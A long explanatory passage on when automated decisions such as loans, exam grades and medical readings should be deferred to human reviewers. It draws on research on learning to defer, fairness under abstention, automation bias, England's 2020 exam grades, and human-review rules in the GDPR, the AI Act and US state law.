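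Reviewers' accuracy can change within a day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 83% of healthy women in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a system that considers when a case arrives and how the reviewer has done recently. On chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist, the average AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.84, but they had exaggerated the simulated fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart. When they replayed the real answers of three people labelling ordinary photographs, accuracy improved by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the 0.8-point gain could have been due to chance.

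A lender waits three years for loan outcomes, so its system can't use an officer's results from Monday to decide whether to defer to her on Tuesday. It could still use a regular pattern, such as worse decisions late in the day. In the photograph experiment, withholding all feedback lowered performance by at most 0.36 points when the reviewer followed the usual pattern. Mou and colleagues also warn that a system that rarely defers can't detect when a reviewer recovers, and that employers could misuse the records to monitor staff. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which reviewers come and go, but tests this case on simulated reviewers.

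The deferral rule can make reviewers less accurate. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three common rules on chest X-rays, about 3% of which showed a collapsed lung. When set to defer 10% of all cases, the rules deferred between 38% and 48% of the collapsed lungs. The researchers then asked 226 people to sort 150 deferred photographs of galaxies into two types. People whose photographs were mostly of one type were less accurate on that type than people who saw a more even mix, probably because people expect a mix of answers and start to doubt themselves when the same one keeps coming up.

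These were volunteers looking at galaxies, so the size of the effect may be quite different for loan officers. But the result undermines the assumption in both Chow's rule and learning to defer that a reviewer's error rate stays the same whatever cases the system sends her. A lender should measure *r* on the files its rule actually defers.

### How abstaining can widen gaps between groups

A system that abstains from deciding some cases can become more accurate on average but less accurate for a minority. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found that abstaining widened the accuracy gap between groups on five sets of images and text. On one language task, halving the share of cases decided raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-off group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. On a set of photographs, the worst-off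 group's accuracy fell as the system abstained more.

The reason is that abstaining removes the cases a model is unsure about and leaves the confident ones, including its confident mistakes. Take two groups of 100 people:

| | Confident and right | Unsure and right | Unsure and wrong | Confident and wrong | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 60 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 80% | 92% |
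| Minority | 20 | 25 | 25 | 30 | 45% | 40% |

A model can make many of its confident mistakes in one group when it relies on a shortcut that fails for that group. Jones and colleagues give the example of a model that detects fluid around the lungs. Doctors usually treat the fluid with a chest tube, so the model can learn to detect the tube instead. It is then confidently wrong about patients who have the fluid but no tube, who may not have been treated yet.

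Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions of confidence, abstaining steadily lowers a group's accuracy if the model was wrong about more than half the group. If the model was right about more than half, abstaining raises accuracy, but the gap between groups can still grow. To reduce the gap, they train the model to do as well as possible on its worst group. This made accuracy much more even across groups, and abstaining then helped every group, though small gaps remained on two of the five datasets. The training requires data on each person's group, which a lender may not have.

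Other researchers change the abstention rule:

- Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, adjust an existing model to meet limits on both unfairness and the rate of abstention. The adjustment needs no records of outcomes.
- *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) requires the error to fall for every subgroup whenever coverage falls.
- *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) also rejects predictions that are at high risk of being unfair. In a test on income data, the largest gap between groups in the rate of wrongly predicting a low income fell from 0.4 to 0.2.

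*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) objects that such methods typically check only broad groups, and that rules based on confidence burden small subgroups most. It proposes abstaining only when the evidence rules out every consistent prediction for a subgroup. This could lead to too little deferral for someone like Joan, because sparse evidence rules out hardly any predictions.

Deferral itself may also harm the people whose cases are deferred most often. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) argue that loan applicants from under-represented groups get uncertain predictions more often, so they wait longer and their outcomes depend more on which officer reviews them. They think this could be unlawful discrimination in the UK. They consider it legally safer to show the officer every prediction and put a yellow warning flag on the uncertain ones, though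 they say it's unclear whether that improves decisions. A flag seems reasonable for Paul, who is in the validated population, but showing an officer Joan's 12% could do more harm than hiding it.

Unequal deferral rates aren't always a fault. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested a system that predicts how pupils will answer maths questions. The system abstained on 19% to 22% of predictions for every gender, but on 15% to 18% for school years 5 to 8 and 22% to 29% for years 9 to 11, probably because older pupils get harder questions. A school that wanted equal rates could set a threshold for each year group, but it would have to accept worse predictions for the older pupils.

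### What happens during the wait

Chow's rule accounts for the reviewer's time, but deferring also makes the person under review wait. If Joan's application takes three weeks, the seller may find another buyer, and an approval will then be worth little to her. A defendant who waits in jail for a bail review has already lost some of the freedom that the review is supposed to decide. An institution that weighs harm to the person, as Cen and Raghavan propose, has to include the harm caused by waiting when it decides whether to defer.

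The harm done by waiting for a review depends mainly on the default, which is what happens until someone decides. Walter's insurer has to decide on day 14 whether to keep paying for his nursing care. Suppose a review takes five days, and the threshold would be 0.20 without the wait. If the insurer stops paying in the meantime, Walter may have to go home before he can get out of bed alone, which is nearly as bad as a wrong refusal. If we count that harm as 0.30, the threshold rises to 0.50 and the system never defers. If the insurer keeps paying until the review is over, the only loss is a few days' fees, perhaps 0.02, and the threshold is 0.22.

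A harsh default therefore hurts those who wait and makes the rule send fewer people for review. It also gives the institution a reason to be slow, since an insurer that doesn't pay during reviews saves money every day it delays. An insurer that does pay will want to finish them quickly. Changing the default can help Walter more than any adjustment to the 0.20.

No default is harmless in every case. A dangerous defendant who is released until the hearing may hurt someone, and a lender can't lend Joan the price of a house for just three weeks. But the lender can hold its interest rate for her and tell her straight away that a person is reading her file.

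### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams because of COVID-19. They included A levels, which English students usually take at 18 and which decide most university places. Ofqual, the exams regulator, had to find another way to produce grades, and its *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the method in detail.

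Teachers gave each student a grade and ranked the students in each subject. A statistical model then calculated how many of each grade a school should get, starting from its results in that subject in recent years. The model adjusted these numbers if the current students had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors, and students received the grades in rank order. In Ofqual's example, 6 of a school's 89 past students, or 6.7%, had got the top grade, A\*. Before adjustments, a class of 30 at that school would get two. A student's own earlier results affected only the prediction for the group. A brilliant student at a school that had never had an A\* could get one only if the adjustments added one to the school's allocation.

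Ofqual accepted that the model was unreliable for small groups, and it used a validity check based on size. The measure was the harmonic mean of the number of entries in 2020 and the number in the school's past data, which is 2*ab* ÷ (*a* + *b*) and stays low if either number is low:

| Harmonic mean | Basis of the grades |
|---|---|
| Below 5, or no past data | Teachers' grades |
| 5 to 15 | A mixture, with more weight on the model as the number rises |
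| Above 15 | The model, using only the teachers' ranking |

A class with 8 students in 2020 and 24 in the past data had a harmonic mean of 12, so the teachers' grades got 30% of the weight. If the teachers gave half the class an A or better and the model predicted a quarter, the target for that share was 32.5%.

Ofqual knew that deferring to teachers would raise grades. Almost all the teachers it interviewed said they had generally predicted how students would do on a "good day", according to Ofqual's summary. Teachers overall gave an A or better to 37.7% of entries, compared with 25.2% in 2019. Before choosing thresholds of 5 and 15, Ofqual simulated three pairs, assuming that teachers overgraded 30% of students. The proportion of A grades or better rose by 0.4 percentage points with thresholds of 1 and 10, 0.9 with 5 and 15, and 1.5 with 10 and 20.

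The students who gained were in small classes. In German, 70% of schools were below the lower threshold, and the share of grades at A or better was 15.8 percentage points above the statistical prediction. In maths, only 9% of schools were below it, and the difference was 0.4 points. The share of grades at A or better rose by 4.7 points at independent schools, which charge fees, and by 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges, probably because independent schools have more small classes. Ofqual said that results for each type of school also change in an ordinary year, but between 2018 and 2019 no type had changed by as much as two points.

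Ofqual had considered lowering everyone else's grades to offset the generous ones, but decided against it because this would have penalized students in large classes. Those students still had to compete with the generously graded ones for the same university places. Overall, the process lowered 39% of the A-level grades that teachers had submitted and raised about 2%.

Students got their results on 13 August. Many lost university places and protested that Ofqual had judged them by how other people had done at their school, which is Joan's complaint about permission. Scotland had already dropped a similar system on 11 August after an outcry there. On 17 August, the authorities in England gave way and decided to award the teachers' grades (Ofqual, *Letter to Heads of Centre*, 2020). Under the final arrangement, each student got the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade (Ofqual,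 *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). As a result, at least 37.7% of A-level grades were an A or better, about one and a half times the share in 2019.

The size check was a sensible response to weak evidence, but it had two flaws. It passed small classes to people who were known to be lenient, so being deferred was an advantage. It also tested only the size of the group, so it could not pick out an exceptional student in a class of 40. Ofqual let a student who thought she would have done better sit an exam in the autumn, but the lower grade stood until then, and the university year would already have started. The final arrangement let the higher grade stand instead, which made grades much higher overall.

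A better rule might have sent the largest disagreements to human review. The model cut roughly 25,000 A-level grades, about 3.5% of the total, by two grades or more. Having examiners review those students' coursework and mock exams would have been a big job for one summer, but it would have covered many of the students with the most reason to complain.

### A policy for the lender

Joan's lender can combine the pieces in a fixed order:

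1. **Validity.** Before anyone looks at the score, the software checks whether the applicant belongs to the validated population. If not, the file goes to an officer who knows that kind of income, and she doesn't see the score.
2. **Uncertainty.** For everyone else, the software defers if the predicted risk is between 8% and 30%. The officer sees the score and has to contact the applicant.
3. **Request.** Anyone the software refuses can ask for a review and send new evidence. The refusal letter explains how, and says whom the formula is for.

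The applicants from earlier would then go different ways:

| Applicant | Predicted risk | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Joan, a self-employed roofer | 12%, with almost no relevant evidence | The validity check sends her to an officer who can read a building firm's accounts |
| Ben, who has almost no credit history | 60%, from his postcode | The validity check flags the gaps in his file, and an officer asks for rent receipts |
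| Paul, whose debts are about to disappear | 12% | He is within the band, so an officer calls him and can learn about the settlement |
| Rosa, who missed payments while in hospital | 60% | The software refuses her, and she asks for a review and sends her hospital records |

Paul is partly lucky, since the rule defers his case only because his score is near the limit. If his predicted risk had been 35%, he would have had to make a request like Rosa's.

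Suppose the lender gets 10,000 applications. The validity check flags 575, as in the earlier detector example, another 900 fall within the band, and 120 people ask for a review. That makes 1,595 reviews, for a coverage of 84%. If the officers can handle only 1,300, the lender should narrow the band until it contains about 605 people, because those near its edges gain least from a review. It should still review the applicants flagged by the validity check, because it has no trustworthy score for them, and those who ask for a review, because their requests are the most likely to contain a fact the formula lacks.

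The lender also needs a default for files awaiting review. It could hold the quoted interest rate during a review and promise a decision within ten working days. If an officer misses the deadline, the file should go to a more senior officer. An automatic refusal would put Joan back where she started after a two-week wait.

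## When the law requires a human decision

So far the lender has reviewed files by choice. European Union law would make some of those reviews compulsory. It would give Paul a clear route to a human reviewer but would do much less for Joan, whose problem is that nobody has tested the formula on people like her.

### Article 22, element by element

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone and that have a legal or similarly significant effect on them.

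A company can't avoid the article by having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal. In guidelines they endorsed in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. *Meaningful human involvement* is review by someone with the authority, information and time to change the outcome. A loan officer who gets 40 seconds for Joan's file has the authority to change the decision but too little time to assess it.

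A legal effect changes someone's rights, as when an agency cancels a housing benefit. The GDPR's preamble lists automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without any human intervention as examples of similarly significant effects. Joan's refusal letter clearly has such an effect.

Even then, a company may automate the decision in three situations: when this is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorizes it, or when the person explicitly consents. (Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.) Lenders can't easily rely on consent, because it must be freely given, and an applicant who can't get a mortgage any other way has little choice.

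A company that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must provide suitable safeguards. So the article often permits an automated refusal, as long as someone will reconsider it on request. It doesn't set a deadline for the review or specify what evidence the reviewer must consider.

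The GDPR doesn't cover criminal investigations, which fall under a separate directive. Aziz Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) read Article 22 as a fairly broad right to opt out. The EU's Court of Justice later interpreted the article more strictly, as a prohibition that protects people whether or not they invoke it.

### When a score is already the decision

The Court took that view in the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, gave an applicant known as OQ a poor score, and a lender then refused OQ a loan. When OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, the bureau outlined its method but kept the weights secret. It argued that it made no decisions, since the lender had refused the loan.

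The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If the Court had ruled otherwise, the rules for automated decisions would not have required SCHUFA to explain the score to OQ. The lender, which made the decision, couldn't have explained the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA calculated it.

The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The ruling's effect is less clear when a lender uses the score less mechanically. Suppose two lenders buy the same score, and one refuses 98 of every 100 applicants below its cutoff without asking them anything. The other asks all 100 for documents and approves 30. The score probably counts as a decision at the first lender but not at the second, so the bureau's legal duties depend on how its customers use the score, which it may not know.

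The refusal rate isn't conclusive either, for the same reason that the Dutch probation officers' agreement with OxRec couldn't show how much they relied on it. A court would also need to know what the officers looked at and whether they ever departed from the score for a reason.

If the score is a decision, the bureau itself needs one of the three exceptions. It usually has no contract with the applicant, so it will probably look for a law that authorizes scoring. The Court expressed serious doubts about the German provision and left the question to the German court. Human intervention at a bureau is also of limited use to the applicant, because the bureau's staff can correct a score but can't approve a loan.

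### What the company has to explain

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, rated her a poor credit risk. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data to reach that result.

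Handing over a complicated formula wouldn't satisfy this duty, because most people couldn't use it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that part of the explanation is a trade secret, it must show that part to the regulator or court, which then weighs the secret against the person's right to know.

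Joan's lender could comply with one sentence telling her that if her debt payments had been 40% of her income instead of 45%, her predicted risk would have fallen just below 10% and she would have got the loan. Paul would get the same sentence, and it would be very useful to him. He would learn that his debt ratio decided the matter, and he has a signed settlement that will bring that ratio down to 25%.

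The sentence is accurate for Joan but leaves out the main weakness in the lender's case, that nearly all the earlier borrowers were salaried. The ruling concerns how the company used her data, and doesn't clearly require it to tell her whose data it used to build the formula or whether anyone had tested the formula on people with seasonal incomes.

### The proposed amendment

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The new version would have opened by stating when a company may automate a decision, instead of stating the person's right. The campaign network EDRi (2026) objected that the change moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

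The Commission's proposal would let a lender rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. This change is less visible but may matter more to lenders, who at present can't be sure when automation is "necessary" for a contract. On a strict reading, automation is never necessary if a loan officer could have made the decision, which is true of nearly every loan.

The member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, accepted the second change but resisted the first. An explanatory note from April, the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition and its limited exceptions, and clarifies that automation can be necessary even when it isn't the only way to decide. The May compromise text, the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again words the article as a right and keeps human intervention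 and the chance to give one's view and contest the decision.

That would be a reasonable trade for Paul. He could no longer argue that the lender shouldn't have automated his refusal, but he would keep the right to show his settlement to a person.

A separate amendment could make it harder to get an explanation. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. A company might then be able to turn down a refused borrower who wants to know the logic so that she can fight the refusal. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the data protection authorities said the test should instead be abusive intention, and the Council's May text adopted such a test. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) points to Uber drivers who used access requests for a purpose beyond data protection, to defend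 their rights as workers.

None of this is law yet, and the existing Article 22 applies until the EU institutions agree. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but White (2026), in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, notes that talks can't start until the European Parliament has a position too. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to have one in February. In June, a draft from two parliamentary committees largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier draft had proposed, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

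### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 22 applies only if no human is meaningfully involved. The EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which software assists a person, if the system counts as high-risk. Most systems for judging creditworthiness and job applicants do. The duties for such stand-alone systems were postponed and now start on 2 December 2027 (NautaDutilh, *The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

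Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, reverse that output, and decide not to use the system. Developers must also help those people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer. Article 14 generally doesn't require anyone to approve each decision. An exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, where two competent people usually have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

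Article 26 covers *deployers*, the organizations that use the system. A lender would have to follow the developer's instructions, monitor how the system works, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and tell applicants that it uses such a system. A training podcast compared the judgement of Dutch probation staff to tossing a coin, so the probation service would have had trouble with these duties.

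Article 86 gives individuals the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must significantly affect them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even when a human made the final decision, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

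The two laws therefore leave a gap. Suppose a loan officer spends ten minutes on Rosa's file, follows the score and refuses her. The decision wasn't solely automated, so she can't demand human intervention under Article 22. The AI Act would entitle her to an explanation and a trained officer, but not to reconsideration by a second person.

### People the system wasn't built for

Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act expressly requires a system to stop when it recognizes that a person is outside its intended population. Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies depends on how the lender made the decision and how much the decision affects the applicant, so a roofer and a bookkeeper have the same rights under it.

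Several AI Act duties come close. Article 10 governs training data, so it takes effect before anyone applies for anything. The developer must state in the instructions what the system is for and, where appropriate, how well it performs on the groups it is meant for. A deployer that controls the input data must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The people overseeing the system must be able to spot anomalies.

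Suppose a software company sells Joan's lender its formula with the instruction "for salaried applicants only". The lender would break Article 26 by using the formula on Joan, so in practice it would need an eligibility check. If the instruction were "for home loan applicants", the lender could score Joan and still follow it. A lender that builds its own formula writes its own instructions, and if they are vague, it has less to comply with.

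The duty to enable people to notice anomalies won't reliably fill the gap. Joan's 12% looks normal on a screen, and an officer would have to know what the training files contained to see a problem. A rule requiring deployers to check whether each case fits the population the system was validated on, and to send those that don't to a person, would address her problem directly.

### Britain, California and Colorado

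Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the British version of Article 22. Since February 2026, organizations have generally been able to automate significant decisions without showing that automation is necessary or getting consent, though strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Organizations must still tell people about these decisions and let them give their views, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

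The British act defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Anyone applying that test has to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. This is similar to the approach in *SCHUFA*, which British courts may consider but needn't follow. Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful, so the threshold could change without a new act.

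California's privacy regulator has written rules for automated decisions about lending, housing, education, work and healthcare, and businesses that use them have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They define human involvement more specifically than the text of Article 22 does. A person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

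Californians can opt out before the decision, but a business usually doesn't have to offer this if it lets them appeal to a qualified human reviewer who can overturn the result. Some decisions about hiring, admissions and the allocation of work are exempt from the opt-out if the tool works as intended and doesn't discriminate unlawfully. The state's privacy law also exempts data covered by the federal privacy statute for financial institutions, so these rules would do little to help Joan with her mortgage. Other federal law entitles her to know the lender's main reasons for refusing her, but not to have a person review the decision.

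Colorado's legislature passed a broader law in 2024. It covered decisions in which a high-risk system was a substantial factor, even if a human made them. Someone who got an adverse result could learn the principal reasons, correct wrong data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible. In 2025, legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 after failing to agree on changes. The 2024 text is therefore more useful as an example of how to write these rights than as a guide to what Colorado companies must do today.

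| Law | What triggers human review | Who may ask for it | What the reviewer must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision made solely by computer, under the contract or consent exception | The person affected | Hear the person and change the decision |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Use of a high-risk system, from 2 December 2027 | Nobody needs to ask, because oversight is a standing duty | Understand the system's limits and reverse its output |
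| UK act of 2025 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | The person affected | Consider the person's representations and change the decision |
| California's rules | A listed decision made without human involvement, from 1 January 2027 | The person, by opting out or appealing | Interpret the output, weigh the person's evidence and overturn the decision |
| Colorado's 2024 text | An adverse decision in which a high-risk system was a substantial factor | The person affected | Review the decision on appeal, if technically feasible |

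Only Colorado's text would have given Rosa an appeal after the officer's ten-minute review. The other laws that let people ask for a human reviewer stop applying once a human has taken a real part in the decision. That seems backwards when that person may have relied heavily on the score. None of the British or American rules expressly requires a system to recognize Joan as an outsider.

### Huq's alternative

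Huq doubts that the law should aim for a right to a human decision. He considers four possible justifications: that humans are more accurate overall, that people have an interest in taking part and receiving reasons, that machines don't give reasoned or individualized decisions, and that automation harms society more widely. He concludes that none justifies such a right in general. For concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination, he thinks a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court, would usually be better than a right to a human one.

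The argument covers only decisions that institutions make in large numbers and have enough past data on, such as those about welfare, hiring and bail. It leaves out many matters that courts now decide at trial. For the decisions it does cover, Huq thinks the contrast between human and machine is less sharp than it looks, because people design the systems and act on their results. He therefore treats the question as when a human takes part rather than whether one does.

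One of his examples shows how insisting on human decisions can cause harm. Flint, Michigan, had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018 the city gave in to community pressure, went back to human decisions, and found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Some residents presumably kept their bad pipes for longer as a result.

Another of Huq's examples supports human review. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she was denied federal housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only when a conscientious person looked into it. Huq could answer that the check was badly made, and that a right to a good one would have protected everyone it wrongly flagged, including people whose cases nobody looked into carefully.

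His proposal would help Joan more than Article 22 does. She could argue that the lender has no evidence that its formula is calibrated for self-employed people, and a ruling in her favour would help every self-employed applicant after her. But the lender has only 60 non-salaried borrowers on file, too few to show whether the formula is calibrated for them, so whichever side has the burden of proof would lose. The *Ewert* judgment suggests that it is fairer to put that burden on the institution, since only it has the records.

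Huq's right to a well-calibrated decision would do nothing for Paul. If the lender proves that exactly 12% of people with his figures default, he has had a well-calibrated decision, but the lender still hasn't seen the settlement in his desk drawer. The right covers more than statistical calibration, but unless it includes a chance to add facts, it fails people who are exceptions for reasons that aren't on file.

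### Being heard, getting reasons and holding someone responsible

Paul's case is the best argument for participation, since he knows something decisive that the lender doesn't. The law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued in 2021 for a right to contest AI decisions, partly because the people affected may have information like this. Such a right fits Huq's point about timing, because a machine can decide first and a person can hear the objection afterwards. Article 22's safeguards already work roughly this way.

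But a language model might also be able to ask Paul whether his debts are about to change, read the settlement and rerun the formula with a ratio of 25. If it did this reliably, the interest in adding facts wouldn't explain why he needs a human. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued in 2019 that a human is needed because those who judge others should themselves be liable to judgement under the same rules. A juror could one day be a defendant, unlike a computer. This argument is persuasive for criminal verdicts but less so for mortgages, where most applicants would probably prefer a quick approval from a machine to a refusal from a loan officer who also has a mortgage.

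Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR and AI Act*, points out that the usual explanations of complex models only approximate how the model reached its result, so they can be wrong or create unwarranted trust. Douglas would therefore limit full automation to models simple enough to interpret, a standard Joan's two-input formula would meet. This is a good argument against using models that can't be explained, but it gives little support to a right to a human decision, since people also give reasons that aren't the real ones, and often, as with the judge who sentenced Loomis, nobody can check.

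Douglas goes further and would not automate any prediction that depends on human agency, including whether someone will default on a car loan. But human review doesn't avoid the problem, because a loan officer has to make the same prediction.

The argument from responsibility is that someone should have to answer for a decision that harms a person. The lender is already legally responsible whether a human or a formula refused Paul, so he doesn't need an officer's name to complain or sue. Naming an officer can even lead to the wrong person being blamed. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, and a reviewer with 40 seconds per file could easily become one. Responsibility is a better reason for human review when the officer has the power to approve Paul this afternoon and tell whoever maintains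 the form that it needs a box for debts that are about to end.

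## Running human review and checking that it works

The lender's officers can help Paul only if they have time to call him. Suppose 10,000 applications arrive in a week and the validity check flags 575 of them. At 20 minutes each, the flagged files take about 192 hours, the full working week of five officers. If an officer costs $60 an hour, the lender pays $11,500 a week, or $20 a file. Only about 80 of the 575 applicants are really outside the validated population, so the lender spends about $144 for each one it finds.

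Five officers are only just enough, so if one is ill, the other four finish 460 files and 115 people wait until the following week. The lender also reviews applicants near the limit and those who ask for a review, which brings the total to 1,595 files and the number of officers needed to about 14.

Twenty minutes is also the wrong length for most of these files. An officer may see in five minutes that a file was flagged because of a typing error or a harmless oddity, while Joan's accounts could take an hour and a half. If the officers spend five minutes on each of the 575 flagged files and another 90 minutes on each of the 80 real outsiders, they need only 168 hours, and Joan's file gets 95 minutes instead of 20. This works only if five minutes is enough to tell the two kinds of file apart.

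### What the reviewer sees and can do

The lender should tell the officer why it flagged a file, because the word "flagged" alone doesn't tell her what to look for and may make her suspicious of the applicant. In Joan's file, the lender could write that it has tested its formula almost entirely on salaried borrowers. In Paul's, it could write that his score is near the limit and that the officer should ask whether his income or debts are about to change.

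Joan's officer doesn't see a score. Paul's officer can write down a provisional decision, then see the 12%, then make a final decision. If the lender keeps all three, it can later measure how often the score changed an officer's mind and whether those changes improved the decision. The Dutch probation service showed staff OxRec's score first and asked for reasons only from those who disagreed. A lender should ask for a sentence of explanation either way, so that agreeing isn't the easier choice.

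Officers also need to be able to phone applicants, ask for documents and approve a loan without a manager's signature. If only overriding the formula requires a signature, a busy officer will follow the formula more often than the evidence justifies.

### When a phone call is worth making

An officer can learn something true and relevant about an applicant that doesn't change the decision. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) argue in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that scarce reviews should go to cases where a new fact could move someone across the cutoff for the decision.

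Suppose the formula would refuse two applicants, one with a 12% risk of default and one with a 30% risk, and a phone call is equally likely to raise or lower either figure by ten percentage points. The applicant at 30% would move to 20% or 40%, and the lender would refuse her either way, so the call has no value to the lender. The applicant at 12% would move to 22% or 2%. If the profit on a good loan is 1, then at 2% approving him costs 0.18 on average and refusing him costs 0.98, so the lender gains 0.80 by changing its decision. There is an even chance of this, so the call is worth 0.40, which is more than the 0.30 the review costs in staff time.

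Shah and colleagues tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had read for five conditions. The readings greatly improved a computer model's predictions. If doctors act whenever a condition is more likely than not, the readings that improved the predictions most also tended to be the most useful for decisions. But if doctors act only when the probability is above five in six, the same readings would never have changed what the doctors did for 18 of the 25 combinations of radiologist and condition.

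This is a good way to order the files near the lender's limit, but it needs a reliable starting figure. In simulations by Shah and colleagues, some errors in the estimated probabilities made reviews look useful in a quarter to a half of the cases where they had no value. The lender therefore can't use the method to decide whether Joan deserves a call. The method also counts only what the lender gains, and the applicant at 30% may still want someone to listen to her.

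### Automation bias

Automation bias can lead people to follow a computer's wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because the computer raised no alarm. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Experience protected the radiologists only partly. When the suggestion was wrong rather than right, the share of scans classified correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

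Making people think before they see the computer's answer seems to help them avoid accepting its mistakes. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, 199 people chose ingredients that would lower the carbohydrates in a meal, with suggestions from an AI. Some had to decide before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These people accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who got the suggestion with an explanation, though they still accepted some. They tended to dislike the designs that helped them most. A loan officer with 100 files a week might start entering a careless first answer just to see the computer's score, so a lender that adopts the method should check the quality of those first answers.

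Getting officers to disagree more often may not help the lender, since most of the bail judges who overruled their algorithm did worse than it would have done alone. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI on their own. That supports sending officers the cases they judge better than the AI does, rather than having them glance at every file.

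### Green's argument against relying on oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. These policies generally rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, but according to Green, the vast majority of research suggests people can't do this reliably.

Green argues that these policies can also do harm. An agency can justify adopting a faulty algorithm it would otherwise struggle to defend by promising that a person will check the results. The promise reassures the public without improving the algorithm, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer. The Dutch probation service gave this kind of assurance about OxRec, but its staff never noticed the swapped formulas.

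Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm before they use it, rather than drop human review and leave decisions to computers. An agency would have to explain in a written report why an algorithm suits the decision at all, and provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the report, and the agency could use the algorithm only after the report was approved. Some algorithms would fail at this stage, because a human reviewer can't make up for a tool that violates people's rights or suits the task badly.

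The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too broad if it means they never can. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, for instance, caught many badly wrong scores. But nobody could have known this without checking, which supports Green's demand for evidence. Public approval is harder to require of a private lender and could be slow even for a government. The demand for evidence applies to both, but policymakers still often skip it. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes keeping a human in the loop as quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI.

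### A routing system that passed a trial

Researchers in Sweden gathered evidence of this kind for breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared that routine with one in which an AI system's score determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan. The AI also helped the radiologists find cancers. The researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to the AI-supported routine and 52,872 to the standard one, according to the ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

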